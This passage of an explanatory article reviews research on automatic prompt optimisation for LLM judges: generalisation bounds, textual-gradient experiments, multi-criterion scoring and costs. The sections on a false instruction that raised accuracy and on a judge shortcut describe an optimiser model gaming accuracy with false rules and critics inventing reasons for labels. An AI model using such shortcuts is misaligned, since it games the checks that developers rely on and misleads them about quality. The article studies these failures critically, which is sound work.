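where m is the number of labelled cases, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and P(p) is the probability a language model gives to the text of prompt p before the search. A long or unusual prompt has a low P(p), so its bound is looser.

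Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested a related bound on hate speech detection, using a few hundred cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They modified ProTeGi to search for the prompt with the lowest bound instead of the highest accuracy. The best prompt was "Is this hate speech?" Its bound limited the error on new cases to at most 46.8%, with 90% confidence. The actual test error was 11.2%.

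Optimising for accuracy alone produced a 30-word definition of hate speech with a test error of 14.1% and a bound of 163%, which is useless because an error can't exceed 100%. A hand-written one-line question had a test error of 14.5%. The confidence intervals for all these test errors overlap, so there is no clear evidence that any of the prompts was better than the others.

Bounds can be much tighter with more data. Madras and colleagues report that in earlier work on image classification by Akinwande and colleagues, the bounds often came within a few percentage points of the test error. Detailed judge prompts tend to have looser bounds because they are long. If each word reduced P(p) as much as in the 30-word definition, a 300-word judge prompt would need more than 40,000 labelled cases to bring the bound from the formula above within 10 percentage points of the measured error.

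A fresh test set uses labelled cases far more efficiently. If the prompt is chosen in advance, the bound doesn't need a term for the prompt's probability. With 160 new cases, a standard bound then puts the true error at most 8.5 points above the measured error, with 90% confidence. Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. A bound on one prompt's error doesn't show that the prompt is better than another, because a prompt with a looser bound may still make fewer mistakes.

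## Does textual feedback work like a gradient?

A validation set can only choose among the prompts an optimiser writes, so the result also depends on how useful the written criticism is. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what they call the "gradient hypothesis", which holds that a model's feedback behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it.

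If textual feedback worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should produce worse prompts, and so should replacing TextGrad's chain of criticisms with a single request. Many passes over a small training set should also raise accuracy on that set while accuracy on new questions levels off or falls, as happens when engineers train a neural network for too long.

### The experiment

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, both answered the questions and rewrote the prompts. None of the three tasks involved judging:

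- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions written for experts.
- Web of Lies has logic puzzles about which of three people are telling the truth. Sometimes the clues don't settle it, and the right answer for that person is "unknown".
- Multistep Arithmetic has calculations with invented operators.

Each task had 30 training questions and 50 validation questions. The seed prompt was a single sentence, such as "Answer the given multiple choice question.", followed by fixed formatting instructions. Melcer and colleagues did not include a prompt that a person had revised in response to the model's mistakes.

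Each run had ten rounds, with three training questions per round. In the unvalidated runs, every new prompt replaced the old one automatically. In the validated runs, the optimiser wrote three rewrites per round and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt. Melcer and colleagues did 30 unvalidated runs per setting but only five validated ones, because validation used so many model calls. The whole study cost about $42,500.

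They compared the three-call chain with a one-step version, in which the model reads the questions, answers and evaluations and writes a new prompt. They also tested the optimiser with wrong labels and with no labels. On GPQA, the wrong label was always the option after the correct one. On Web of Lies it was a random answer, and on the arithmetic task it was the correct number plus a random integer between −10 and 10.

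The table includes each test's power, which is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Here that size is 0.8 times the standard deviation between runs, which is a large difference.

| Comparison | Significant differences in test accuracy | Power with 30 runs / 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chain against one-step rewrite | Chain better on Web of Lies, unvalidated (p = 0.0037) | 0.79 / 0.12 |
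| Correct against wrong labels | None in 12 tests | 0.79 / 0.12 |
| Correct against missing labels | Correct labels better on Web of Lies, unvalidated, for both the chain (p < 0.0001) and the one-step version (p = 0.0022) | 0.79 / 0.12 |
| Validated against unvalidated runs | None in 24 tests | 0.18 for each test |

The lowest of the 12 p-values for wrong labels was 0.20, so none came close to significance. If wrong labels had caused a large loss in all four settings of a task, the tests would have had a 96% chance of detecting at least one of those losses. But a five-run test on its own is weak evidence, since it would miss a large loss 88% of the time. Even the 30-run tests could easily miss a moderate loss.

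The chain's advantage was also limited to one task. On the arithmetic task, the one-step version may have been better, though the result narrowly missed the study's significance threshold (p = 0.030 against a threshold of 0.025). A developer could reasonably try the one-step version first because it needs one call per rewrite instead of three.

### Why wrong labels did so little harm

Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly adds general instructions, such as telling the model to reason step by step, keep answers within the length limit, or avoid answering "unknown". A model can write such instructions even when the labels are wrong. This may also explain why missing labels hurt performance on Web of Lies but wrong ones did not, since even a random label can show that a definite answer is expected.

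Other experiments fit this explanation. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested three optimisers on questions that require several facts. The seed prompt asked for only a JSON object, and 2.7% of the answers had reasoning before the object. After optimisation the share was 25.7% with TextGrad, 38.9% with GEPA and 62.2% with MIPROv2, and the new prompts scored higher. A person could add one sentence asking for reasoning. Some hand-written judge prompts, such as CloserLook, already ask for an analysis before the rating, so an optimiser that starts from one of them can't gain much this way.

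In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 improve prompts for Llama-2-70B. In one condition they flipped Llama's answers, so that GPT-4 criticised errors Llama had not made. The resulting prompts did about as well as usual on three of four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. From the second round on, more than half of GPT-4's criticisms repeated one it had already made of the same prompt. For instance, it kept recommending that the model count "a" and "an" as one object, even when the prompt already included that rule. Both models are long out of date, and current ones may diagnose errors better.

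The critic can also make sound comments without relying on the label. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of the success signals in a dialogue task. Comments on individual turns, which did not depend on those signals, partly offset the effect of the flipped signals.

However, *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analysed edits made by many optimisers and found that adding general instructions about how to approach a task was correlated with smaller gains on mathematical problems. The instructions may not have caused the difference.

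### No overfitting to the training set, but inflated validation scores

Melcer and colleagues also ran the optimiser for 100 rounds, which took it through the 30 training questions ten times. Accuracy on those questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. When the labels were wrong, the optimised prompts did not make the model reproduce them. This is surprising on GPQA, where a one-line rule to choose the option after the correct one would have fitted the wrong labels. A method that closely followed its training signal should have found that rule, although there were only five runs per task.

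This result is compatible with the inflated validation scores in the previous section, because selection can favour a prompt that scored well by chance even if none of the prompts contains anything about a particular case. If three rewrites give equally sensible general advice and are no better than the current prompt, the highest-scoring one would still appear to gain about 3.3 points on 50 validation questions, according to the earlier formula.

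Hu and Tang's experiment separates the two effects. Their rewriter never saw a validation case, so it couldn't have memorised one, but the reported gains were still too high. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* gives further evidence. Sixteen of its 19 final prompts shared no eight-word sequence with the benchmark questions, and the other three shared only a stock phrase or an answer template. The average gain still shrank between validation and test.

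Optimisers can also overfit in the ordinary way. In a diagnostic experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser received the test questions as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. GPT-5 wrote those prompts and was told not to reuse the questions' scenarios. A check for copied phrases would miss a rule that paraphrases a case or fits only a few cases. The flat training curve that Melcer and colleagues found may therefore depend on the model, the task and the instructions to the rewriter.

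### When validation helped

In the main experiment, validation gave no significant gain, perhaps because 50 questions are too few to rank similar prompts reliably. The tests also had low statistical power. When the training labels were wrong, making the validation labels wrong as well reduced accuracy on the arithmetic task (p = 0.024), which suggests that the validation labels still matter. This was one of six exploratory comparisons, so it needs repeating.

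Validation clearly helped in a different version of the experiment, where the optimiser did not see the correct answers. Instead, a critic model scored each response from 0 to 100 and explained the score, and a second optimiser used the correct answers to improve the critic's prompt. On Web of Lies, validated runs did much better than unvalidated ones (p < 0.0001).

Validation could have achieved this by blocking rewrites that made the prompt worse, or by giving the optimiser several chances per round to find a good one. To separate these effects, Melcer and colleagues did 40 new unvalidated runs, and 15 validated runs for each number of rewrites per round from one to five. With one rewrite per round, validation can only block bad prompts, and it did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.44). With five, accuracy was significantly higher than without validation (p = 0.0014). Accuracy also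 tended to rise with the number of rewrites, though the correlation was weak (Kendall's τ = 0.25).

So on this task, most of the benefit probably came from trying more candidates. Trying more candidates also inflates the winner's score further, so a separate test set is even more important for a developer who uses validation this way. Blocking bad rewrites may matter more elsewhere. The 100-round runs had many chances to find a good prompt but improved little, possibly because later rewrites undid earlier gains.

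### A false instruction that raised accuracy

One of the best Web of Lies prompts, from a validated run with a critic, had eight sections. Melcer and colleagues tested versions that left out one section or contained only one. The gain came from the third section, which told the model to "NEVER accept 'unknown' prematurely" and that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

That claim is false, because some people's truthfulness can't be determined from the clues. But such cases are uncommon, and the model answered "unknown" far too often. Banning that answer makes the model wrong in the few cases where "unknown" is correct, but lets it get many others right. Melcer and colleagues use the term "prevalence hacking" for an instruction that raises accuracy on common answers by telling the model never to choose a rare one.

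They traced the rule to a batch in which the model had answered "unknown" to everything. For one of the puzzles, the critic wrote that all three people were telling the truth and scored the response zero, although the clues did not determine whether one of them was lying. The next call generalised from this error and wrote that the puzzles have definitive answers. The rewriter first added this to the prompt as advice to avoid concluding "unknown" too early, and within two more rounds it had reworded the advice using "NEVER" and "ALWAYS".

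When the feedback included the correct answers, it had to allow for puzzles where "unknown" was right. The resulting prompts usually told the model to try several approaches before giving that answer. This was better advice, but the model often followed it only in part and still answered "unknown" too soon, so the more accurate feedback led to a lower score.

### The same shortcut in a judge

A judge prompt is open to the same problem whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Take the shop's judge again, which accepted 74 of 80 good replies and rejected 10 of 20 bad ones. Suppose a rewrite adds: "Our chatbot's replies are almost always acceptable. Reject one only if it is obviously wrong." The judge might then give these verdicts:

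| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| People reject | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 84% to 85%, so a keep-if-better gate based on accuracy would accept the new prompt. But this rule is harmful, because the judge now lets through 15 bad replies instead of 10, and Cohen's kappa falls from 0.46 to about 0.35. Chance agreement is now 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77, which makes kappa (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77). The useful rule about unanswered questions in the earlier example had a kappa of 0.59, yet its accuracy was 86%, only one point higher.

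The developer has to change the measure to solve this. A larger validation set would not help, because if 80% of the shop's replies really are good, the extra point of accuracy could be real and would show up on new replies too.

This example is invented, but small changes to a judge prompt can shift the judge's acceptance rate without improving its judgement. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that assessed answers about videos. When most of the worked examples it was given had the verdict "yes", its acceptance rate was about 27 points higher on one data set and 16 on the other than with less skewed examples, and kappa was no better. On data where people accept most answers, a shift like this could raise accuracy.

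High accuracy can hide a judge that does worse than chance. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a judge predicted which of two versions of a web page or product would win a trial with real users. Among the predictions it was most confident about, version B won 93.9% of the time. The judge was right in 75.8% of these cases, but all six of its picks for version A were wrong, and it missed both of A's real wins. Its kappa was −0.10. The study therefore bases every acceptance decision on kappa.

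*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that when one label is rare, kappa can fall towards zero even if the judge handles that label well. The paper recommends balanced accuracy instead. In the shop example, the bad rewrite lowers balanced accuracy from 71% to 62.5%, so checking either measure would have led to its rejection.

An optimiser can also guard against the shortcut when it writes the prompt. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser built at Meta for judges that pass or fail code written by an AI agent. Whenever the optimiser adds a reason to fail a change, it must also add a reason to pass one. It scores prompts by Scott's π, which is like kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two raters' combined rates. A judge that passed everything would score −0.08 on the paper's test set.

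The starting prompt was a rubric of five weighted checks, and the labels came from running software tests. On 85 held-out tasks, π rose from 0.36 to 0.60. The judge rejected 64% of the failing changes, up from 50%, and accepted 95% of the good ones, up from 89%. Because both figures rose, the improvement was not just a matter of the judge becoming stricter or more lenient. Only 13 of the tasks were failures, but the improvement was statistically significant compared with the starting rubric with its pass mark tuned on the training data.

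### Evidence that the content of feedback matters

The experiments that are evidence against the gradient hypothesis also show that feedback can help. Melcer and colleagues tested two kinds of rewriting without any questions or labels. Asking the model to rephrase the seed prompt had no measurable effect, but asking it to improve the prompt raised accuracy on GPQA and the arithmetic task, though not on Web of Lies.

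The chain with correct labels beat these "improved" prompts on Web of Lies in unvalidated runs (p ≈ 0.00001) and on the arithmetic task with and without validation (p = 0.0040 and p ≈ 0.00001). The paper's appendix also gives p = 0.0045 for unvalidated runs on GPQA, below the same threshold, although the main text doesn't list it as a gain. The model's own answers therefore seem to help the rewriter, even if the exact labels matter little. *STEVE* (2026) likewise found that feedback on wrong answers raised accuracy, while feedback on right ones lowered it.

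Stronger evidence comes from chemistry. In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) had a model design molecules to bind to a given protein and be suitable as drugs. Chemistry software scored each molecule and supplied details about its properties and about similar known compounds.

| What the model received | Average score, six proteins |
|---|---|
| Written feedback on earlier molecules | 9.91 |
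| Only whether each new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| No feedback, best of many attempts | 8.13 |
| Written feedback shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Shuffled feedback did worse than none, the opposite of what one would expect if any plausible comment were enough. This is probably because the model could not have guessed the software's results, whereas Claude can often answer a science question without its label. Lee and colleagues also optimised prompts, with results similar to GEPA's, but did not repeat the shuffling test in those experiments. They too say that textual feedback "is not a literal gradient" and does not guarantee convergence.

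Feedback on prompts seems to follow the same pattern. *Object Aligner* (2026) compared two kinds of feedback, scores and detailed corrections, on prompts that extract structured data. Corrections helped most when the task had hidden rules, such as a list of codes or a strict format, and added nothing when the format was simple. In *optimize_anything* (2026), breaking the score down by aspect raised the test result from 82.5 to 86.3 and cut the trial runs needed to reach the same validation score from 600 to about 100.

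Written criticism can also lose information. *MoMHa* (2026) optimised a system with several model calls on a text-classification task. The best accuracy during the search was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with full records of the system's actions. The summary probably left out which call had failed. Feedback from another LLM judge may also contain little useful information. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), such feedback improved the transcription of 99 tables by an average of only 0.0001 compared with no feedback.

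### What nobody has tested on judges

Wrong labels might do more harm to a judge prompt than they did in these reasoning tasks. A model can often find the correct answer to a science question without the label, but a judge has to match a particular group of raters, and their labels may be the only evidence of what they accept. If the label on the kettle reply were wrong, the critic would infer that people accept polite replies that don't answer the question. But if optimised judge prompts gain mostly from general advice, wrong labels would again make little difference, and a person could write the same advice without an optimiser.

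None of these studies included that test. Shahidi and colleagues came closest, by flipping 25% of the labels on 185 code changes. Before optimisation, a "teacher" model reads each change with its label and discards the case if it can't explain the label from what the judge will see. This reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%. But they did not optimise a judge on the flipped labels, so it's unclear how much the remaining errors would have hurt the judge's performance.

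Their other results show a risk in asking a critic to explain every label. When the judge was no longer given a correct version of the code, the teacher declined to explain 12 of the 13 failures in the validation set, because the code looked right and only hidden tests revealed the fault. Engineers who reviewed a sample of these cases without knowing the outcome also missed nearly all the failures. TextGrad's critic has no option to decline, so it would have to make up a reason for such a label, and the rewriter could turn that reason into a rule.

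## What goes wrong when one prompt must score several criteria?

A developer often wants several scores for each answer. The shop with the support chatbot might want one score for politeness and another for whether the reply answers the customer's question. The reply about the used kettle should score high on the first and low on the second. G-Eval and HPSS use a separate prompt for each criterion, but a single prompt that covers every criterion needs only one call.

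A prompt that scores several criteria is harder to optimise because a change meant for one criterion can affect the others. If an optimiser makes the prompt stricter about unanswered questions, the judge may also give polite replies lower scores for politeness.

### Five ways to organise the feedback

In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) extended TextGrad to judges that score several criteria. They used SummEval, where experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the article. They used 160 pairs of articles and summaries for optimisation and another 480 for evaluation.

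The seed prompt included an instruction to consider the strengths and flaws of a summary, but it didn't define any of the criteria. The instruction for each criterion was just "Rate from 1 to 5." The judge returned four numbers without explanations, and the optimiser could change only the instructions for the criteria.

Each step followed TextGrad's usual sequence of criticism, suggested edits and a rewrite. Darshan and Divekar varied which of these stages handled the criteria one at a time and which handled all four together.

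| Setting | Criticism | Suggested edits | Rewrite | Judge calls per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four single-criterion prompts | Separate | Separate | Separate | 4 |
| One prompt, all stages separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | 1 |
| One prompt, joint rewrite | Separate | Separate | Joint | 1 |
| One prompt, joint edits and rewrite | Separate | Joint | Joint | 1 |
| One prompt, all stages joint | Joint | Joint | Joint | 1 |

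Each setting had three runs of 12 steps. In the gated runs, the optimiser kept a new prompt only if its MAE on validation data was no higher than the current prompt's. In the ungated runs, it kept every new prompt.

### Results with Qwen3 and DeepSeek v4

The main experiment used the small model Qwen3-8B as the judge and the much larger Qwen3-235B to write the feedback and prompts. Darshan and Divekar then repeated the gated runs with DeepSeek v4 Flash as the judge and DeepSeek v4 Pro as the writer. The table shows how well the seed prompt and the best step correlated with the human ratings, using Spearman correlation averaged over the four criteria.

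| Setting | Qwen3, gated | Qwen3, ungated | DeepSeek v4, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four single-criterion prompts | 0.274 → 0.305 | 0.269 → 0.284 | 0.287 → 0.403 |
| One prompt, all stages separate | 0.284 → 0.284 | 0.283 → 0.283 | 0.384 → 0.421 |
| One prompt, joint rewrite | 0.289 → 0.289 | 0.283 → 0.291 | 0.390 → 0.429 |
| One prompt, joint edits and rewrite | 0.282 → 0.282 | 0.282 → 0.282 | 0.379 → 0.418 |
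| One prompt, all stages joint | 0.285 → 0.296 | 0.287 → 0.287 | 0.383 → 0.409 |

With Qwen3, six of the ten settings never beat "Rate from 1 to 5". The largest gain was 0.031, for single-criterion prompts with the gate. A joint rewrite without the gate gained about 0.007, which is too small to mean much because the one-prompt settings' starting scores varied by as much, from 0.282 to 0.289, even though they all started from the same text. The best step seems to have been chosen by its score on the evaluation data, so luck probably inflates even the larger gains somewhat.

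In the joint-rewrite setting, the gate kept scores roughly level, whereas without it the correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh step. But the gate could not improve on the prompts the optimiser wrote. It also selected prompts by MAE, which can fall without any improvement in the ranking that the final evaluation measured.

Darshan and Divekar point out that the optimisers kept finding prompts with different strengths even when the average did not rise. Their evidence is an increase in hypervolume, which measures the range of trade-offs covered by all the prompts found so far. Adding prompts to a collection can't reduce its hypervolume, so some of this growth could come from noise.

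The DeepSeek results are much more encouraging because every setting improved. The single-criterion prompts improved most, by 0.117, so Darshan and Divekar conclude that the stronger models did not close the gap between optimising one criterion and optimising several.

The four single-criterion prompts gained more from optimisation than the one-prompt settings but still finished lower, at 0.403 compared with 0.409 to 0.429. They had started almost 0.10 below the one-prompt seed, so most of their gain only closed that gap. With the same uninformative instructions, DeepSeek ranked summaries considerably better when it scored all four criteria together. Perhaps listing "consistency" and "fluency" together made it clearer what each was supposed to cover.

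The final DeepSeek scores differ too little, over three runs on one data set, to establish which one-prompt setting is best. But the results do show that an optimiser can improve a prompt that scores several criteria in one call. Both the judge and the writer were stronger than in the Qwen3 experiment, so it's unclear which of them explains the different result.

### Less specific feedback

Darshan and Divekar propose two causes for the poor Qwen3 results. One, which they call gradient dilution, is that feedback becomes less specific when it covers several criteria at once. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each set of suggested edits focused on a given criterion. Edits written for one criterion at a time averaged 9.0, while edits written for several at once averaged 3.7. Focus fell most for consistency, to about 2.5, and least for coherence, to about 5.0.

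The rating still fell from 8.8 to 4.2 when a stronger model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, wrote the suggested edits and Qwen3 models did everything else. Claude also rated how faithfully the rewriter followed the suggestions, and the averages were between 7.8 and 8.8 in every setting. Darshan and Divekar therefore attribute the drop to the suggestions rather than the rewriter.

However, the rating scale makes some of this drop inevitable. Claude had to give a low score to feedback that mostly addressed other criteria. A set of joint edits has to cover all four criteria, so it would get a low rating for each one even if every sentence were precise. The experiment also limited each set of edits to three paragraphs, which left less than one paragraph per criterion in the joint settings. No people checked Claude's ratings.

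The ratings don't predict the gains well either. With Qwen3 and the gate, the two one-prompt settings with focused edits gained nothing, while the setting where every stage was joint gained 0.012. With DeepSeek, joint and separate edits both gained 0.039 when the rewrite was joint. So feedback on four criteria at once is probably less detailed, but there is little evidence that this limited the judges' accuracy.

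### Good instructions that fail together

The other proposed cause is that the instructions interfere with each other when the judge reads them. To test this, Darshan and Divekar took the best instruction for each criterion from the single-criterion runs and put all four into one prompt. They chose the instructions that scored best on the evaluation data, which should have favoured the combined prompt.

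| Spearman correlation, Qwen3 judge | Fluency | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt, one call | 0.366 | 0.208 | 0.308 | 0.256 | 0.284 |
| Four single-criterion prompts | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.305 |
| Best instructions in one prompt | 0.303 | 0.257 | 0.215 | 0.105 | 0.220 |

The combined prompt did worse than the generic prompt, "Rate from 1 to 5". Darshan and Divekar repeated the test with two other ways of choosing the best instructions, and with instructions from the ungated runs. All six combinations did worse than the generic prompt, with averages between 0.120 and 0.232. An instruction that works well alone can therefore make a shared prompt worse, at least with this judge.

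They suggest that the problem arose because the instructions differed so much in length. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens (words or parts of words), while the relevance instruction still had about four. The judge may have focused too much on the long instruction and too little on the short one.

The results for the separate criteria don't fit this explanation well. Relevance had the shortest instruction, but it was the only criterion whose correlation rose in the combined prompt. Fluency had the longest, and its correlation fell. Darshan and Divekar did not test instructions of equal length, which would have been a more direct check.

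Overlap between the instructions is another possible cause. In a published example from another run, the rewritten relevance instruction penalises unsupported claims, which partly duplicates the consistency instruction. A summary with one invented fact could then lose points on both criteria, although the human raters may have marked it down only for consistency. Alternatively, the prompt may have become too long for a small model that had to answer without reasoning, though rules can accumulate even in a prompt with one criterion. The combined test used only Qwen3, and DeepSeek might have done better.

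None of these experiments included a careful hand-written prompt. A person could have copied SummEval's own definitions of the four criteria into the prompt in a few minutes. Those definitions were written to distinguish the criteria from each other, so they might have interfered with each other less than four instructions that an optimiser developed separately.

### Different errors within one criterion

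Feedback can also conflict when a judge gives only one score. Suppose a grader marks answers 0, 1 or 2, and gives a 1 to some answers that deserve 0 and to others that deserve 2. The first error calls for a stricter rule and the second for a more generous one. A critic that sees both in one batch may suggest a change too vague to correct either. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, call this "rule dilution".

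The optimiser CARO counts how often the grader confuses each pair of scores and selects up to four of the most common errors. For each error, a model diagnoses the cause and writes a few rules, with a warning not to make the other errors worse. CARO then tests these sets of rules one at a time, along with a version that combines them.

One task asked children to explain how a falcon sees a pigeon. The full explanation has four steps, from light reaching the pigeon to the falcon's brain processing the image. An answer with one or two correct steps should get a 2, but the grader gave 24 such answers a 1. CARO added a rule to award a 2 for any correct step, which reduced these errors to four, but the grader then gave a 2 to nine answers that deserved a 1. A further rule requiring the child to describe an identifiable step in the light's path cut the new errors to five without bringing back the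 old ones.

Chu and colleagues tested CARO on 24 grading tasks in science and teacher education, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Cohen's kappa on test answers | Expert-written rubric | GradeOpt (mixed errors) | CARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics, 11 tasks | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Teacher education, 8 tasks | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Elementary science, 5 tasks | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

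GradeOpt, an earlier optimiser, gives the critic a mixture of errors. CARO had a higher kappa than GradeOpt on 23 of the 24 tasks and used about a fifth as many model calls. Each test set had only about 40 to 90 answers, so the result for any single task is uncertain, but the pattern across tasks is fairly consistent.

It's less clear how much of the improvement came from separating the errors, because CARO also differs from GradeOpt in how it picks training examples and keeps a variety of prompts. The most direct evidence for separating them is that in about 93% of cases the best final prompt came from rules for a single type of error, not from the combined version. However, CARO tested up to four single-error versions for every combined one, so a single-error version would be best up to 80% of the time even if all the versions were equally good.

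The expert-written rubric is a better baseline than "Rate from 1 to 5", but nobody had revised it in response to the grader's mistakes.

### Criteria that are bad on their own

Sometimes the problem is the criteria themselves rather than combining them in one prompt. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a list of yes/no criteria for each question. The judge checked each criterion separately and preferred the answer with the higher total.

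| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Criteria written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined criteria | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The JudgeBench set used here has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, and PPE has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences. Criteria written from the question alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Darshan and Divekar compare this with their own result, but the judge checked each criterion separately, so crowding within a prompt can't explain the drop. Broad criteria are a more likely explanation. A criterion such as "explains the reasoning" doesn't help the judge choose between two answers that both meet it.

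Shen and colleagues refined the lists by splitting any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers satisfied. They removed duplicate criteria and any that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's. In their best version, they also adjusted the weights so that overlapping criteria did not count several times. The lists grew from about seven criteria to about 20, and the judge became more accurate than it was without a rubric. A long list therefore need not reduce accuracy if the criteria are informative and the judge checks them separately.

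Half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, its best accuracy on JudgeBench was 62.3% instead of 73.3%. JudgeBench includes mathematics and factual questions, so Gemini's answers may have revealed the correct solutions as well as improving the criteria. The study did not compare its refined lists with criteria written by people.

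### What separate calls change

The simplest way to stop criteria from interfering is to score each one in its own call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how much this changes a judge's verdicts. With Qwen3-8B, the same model that Darshan and Divekar used, separate and joint calls gave the same verdict on 82% of criteria for medical conversations, but all the verdicts matched in only 22% of conversations. Repeated runs of the same call agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation can't explain these differences. On scientific questions, the differences grew as the number of criteria in a joint call rose from two to eight.

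But a different verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. The study also compared the judges' verdicts on the medical conversations with GPT-4.1's:

| Agreement with GPT-4.1 (%) | Separate calls | Joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 72.6 |

Joint calls, which score several criteria at once, did better with the two smallest judges and slightly worse with the others. Training Qwen3-8B to give the same verdicts in joint and separate calls made it more consistent, but lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1 in joint calls from 77.3% to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 is also a model, so these figures don't show which method matches people better. Joint calls might help because related criteria can provide useful context, according to the study. This would also fit the higher starting scores in the DeepSeek experiment.

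Separate calls don't guarantee independent scores either. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of answers about images, each call covered one criterion and told the judge to ignore the rest. For some open-ended questions, people preferred one answer on one criterion and a different answer on another. Even the best of 25 models recognised any such conflict in only 66.5% of these cases. In the others, it chose the same answer on both conflicting criteria.

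People also let one quality influence their scores for another, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scores as the leftover correlation between traits. On one set of essays, the median LLM judge had a halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, the median judge had 0.37 and the raters had 0.53 and 0.59. If the human labels contain a halo, a judge that scores each criterion independently may match them less well.

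### What separate calls cost

Scoring each criterion in a separate call often raises the cost by less than it raises the number of requests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three inexpensive judges with one call per text and with one call per criterion, on 1,021 texts with 5,003 criterion checks in total. Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost less than twice as much.

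| Judge | Joint calls | Separate calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.52 | $20.59 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.40 | $4.18 | 1.23 |

Most of the cost was for the text the judges generated, including their reasoning. A judge has to reason about every criterion and explain its verdict whether the criteria are scored together or separately, so splitting the calls doesn't multiply that cost by five. Some providers also charge less for prompt text that many requests share at the start. Without this discount, separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much for Luna. The ratio tends to rise with the number of criteria, and reached 2.47 for Gemini on dialogues with ten criteria.

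Darshan and Divekar's judge would save less, because it wrote only numbers. Most of its cost would come from reading the article and summary, and four separate calls would make it read them four times. The bill could therefore be close to four times as high unless the provider discounts the repeated text. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text in each request, so almost none of their requests got a discount on the text. Putting the text first could reduce the cost, but reordering a prompt can also change the judge's scores, so a developer would need to check the new order against human labels.

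## Why do optimised prompts lose accuracy on new data or with another model?

Rewriting a prompt to correct a judge's mistakes on the training cases can also cause errors on cases the judge used to get right. These new errors go unnoticed if the validation set has few cases of that kind.

In the shop example, the kettle case led to a rule to reject replies that leave the question unanswered, and that rule applies to nearly every reply. Suppose the next few failures also concern returns, and the rewriter adds, "Reject replies about returns that do not state the policy on used items." This corrects the new failures. But a customer who asks how to send back an unopened toaster doesn't need the policy on used items, and the judge would now reject a good answer that leaves it out.

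*Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) describes this pattern with a simple model of how much accuracy each new rule adds to a prompt. The gain starts high because the first rules correct common errors. Later rules cover rare cases, may conflict with older rules, and make the prompt harder for a small language model to follow. Eventually the gain reaches zero, and each further rule lowers accuracy. The paper's model doesn't predict how many rules this takes, so developers have to find the limit by testing.

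### Repeated training on hard cases

*STEVE* includes an example of such a decline, on a reasoning task rather than a judging one. Rewriting the starting prompt in response to failures raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%. Further rewriting produced a prompt of more than 1,000 tokens, and after 12 steps accuracy had fallen to 73.2%.

According to the paper, the optimiser adds a detailed procedure for each hard case, and these procedures lower accuracy on easy cases. For example, telling a model to list every object, sort the objects into categories and count only the valid categories may help it with a tricky counting puzzle but make it worse at "count the number of apples".

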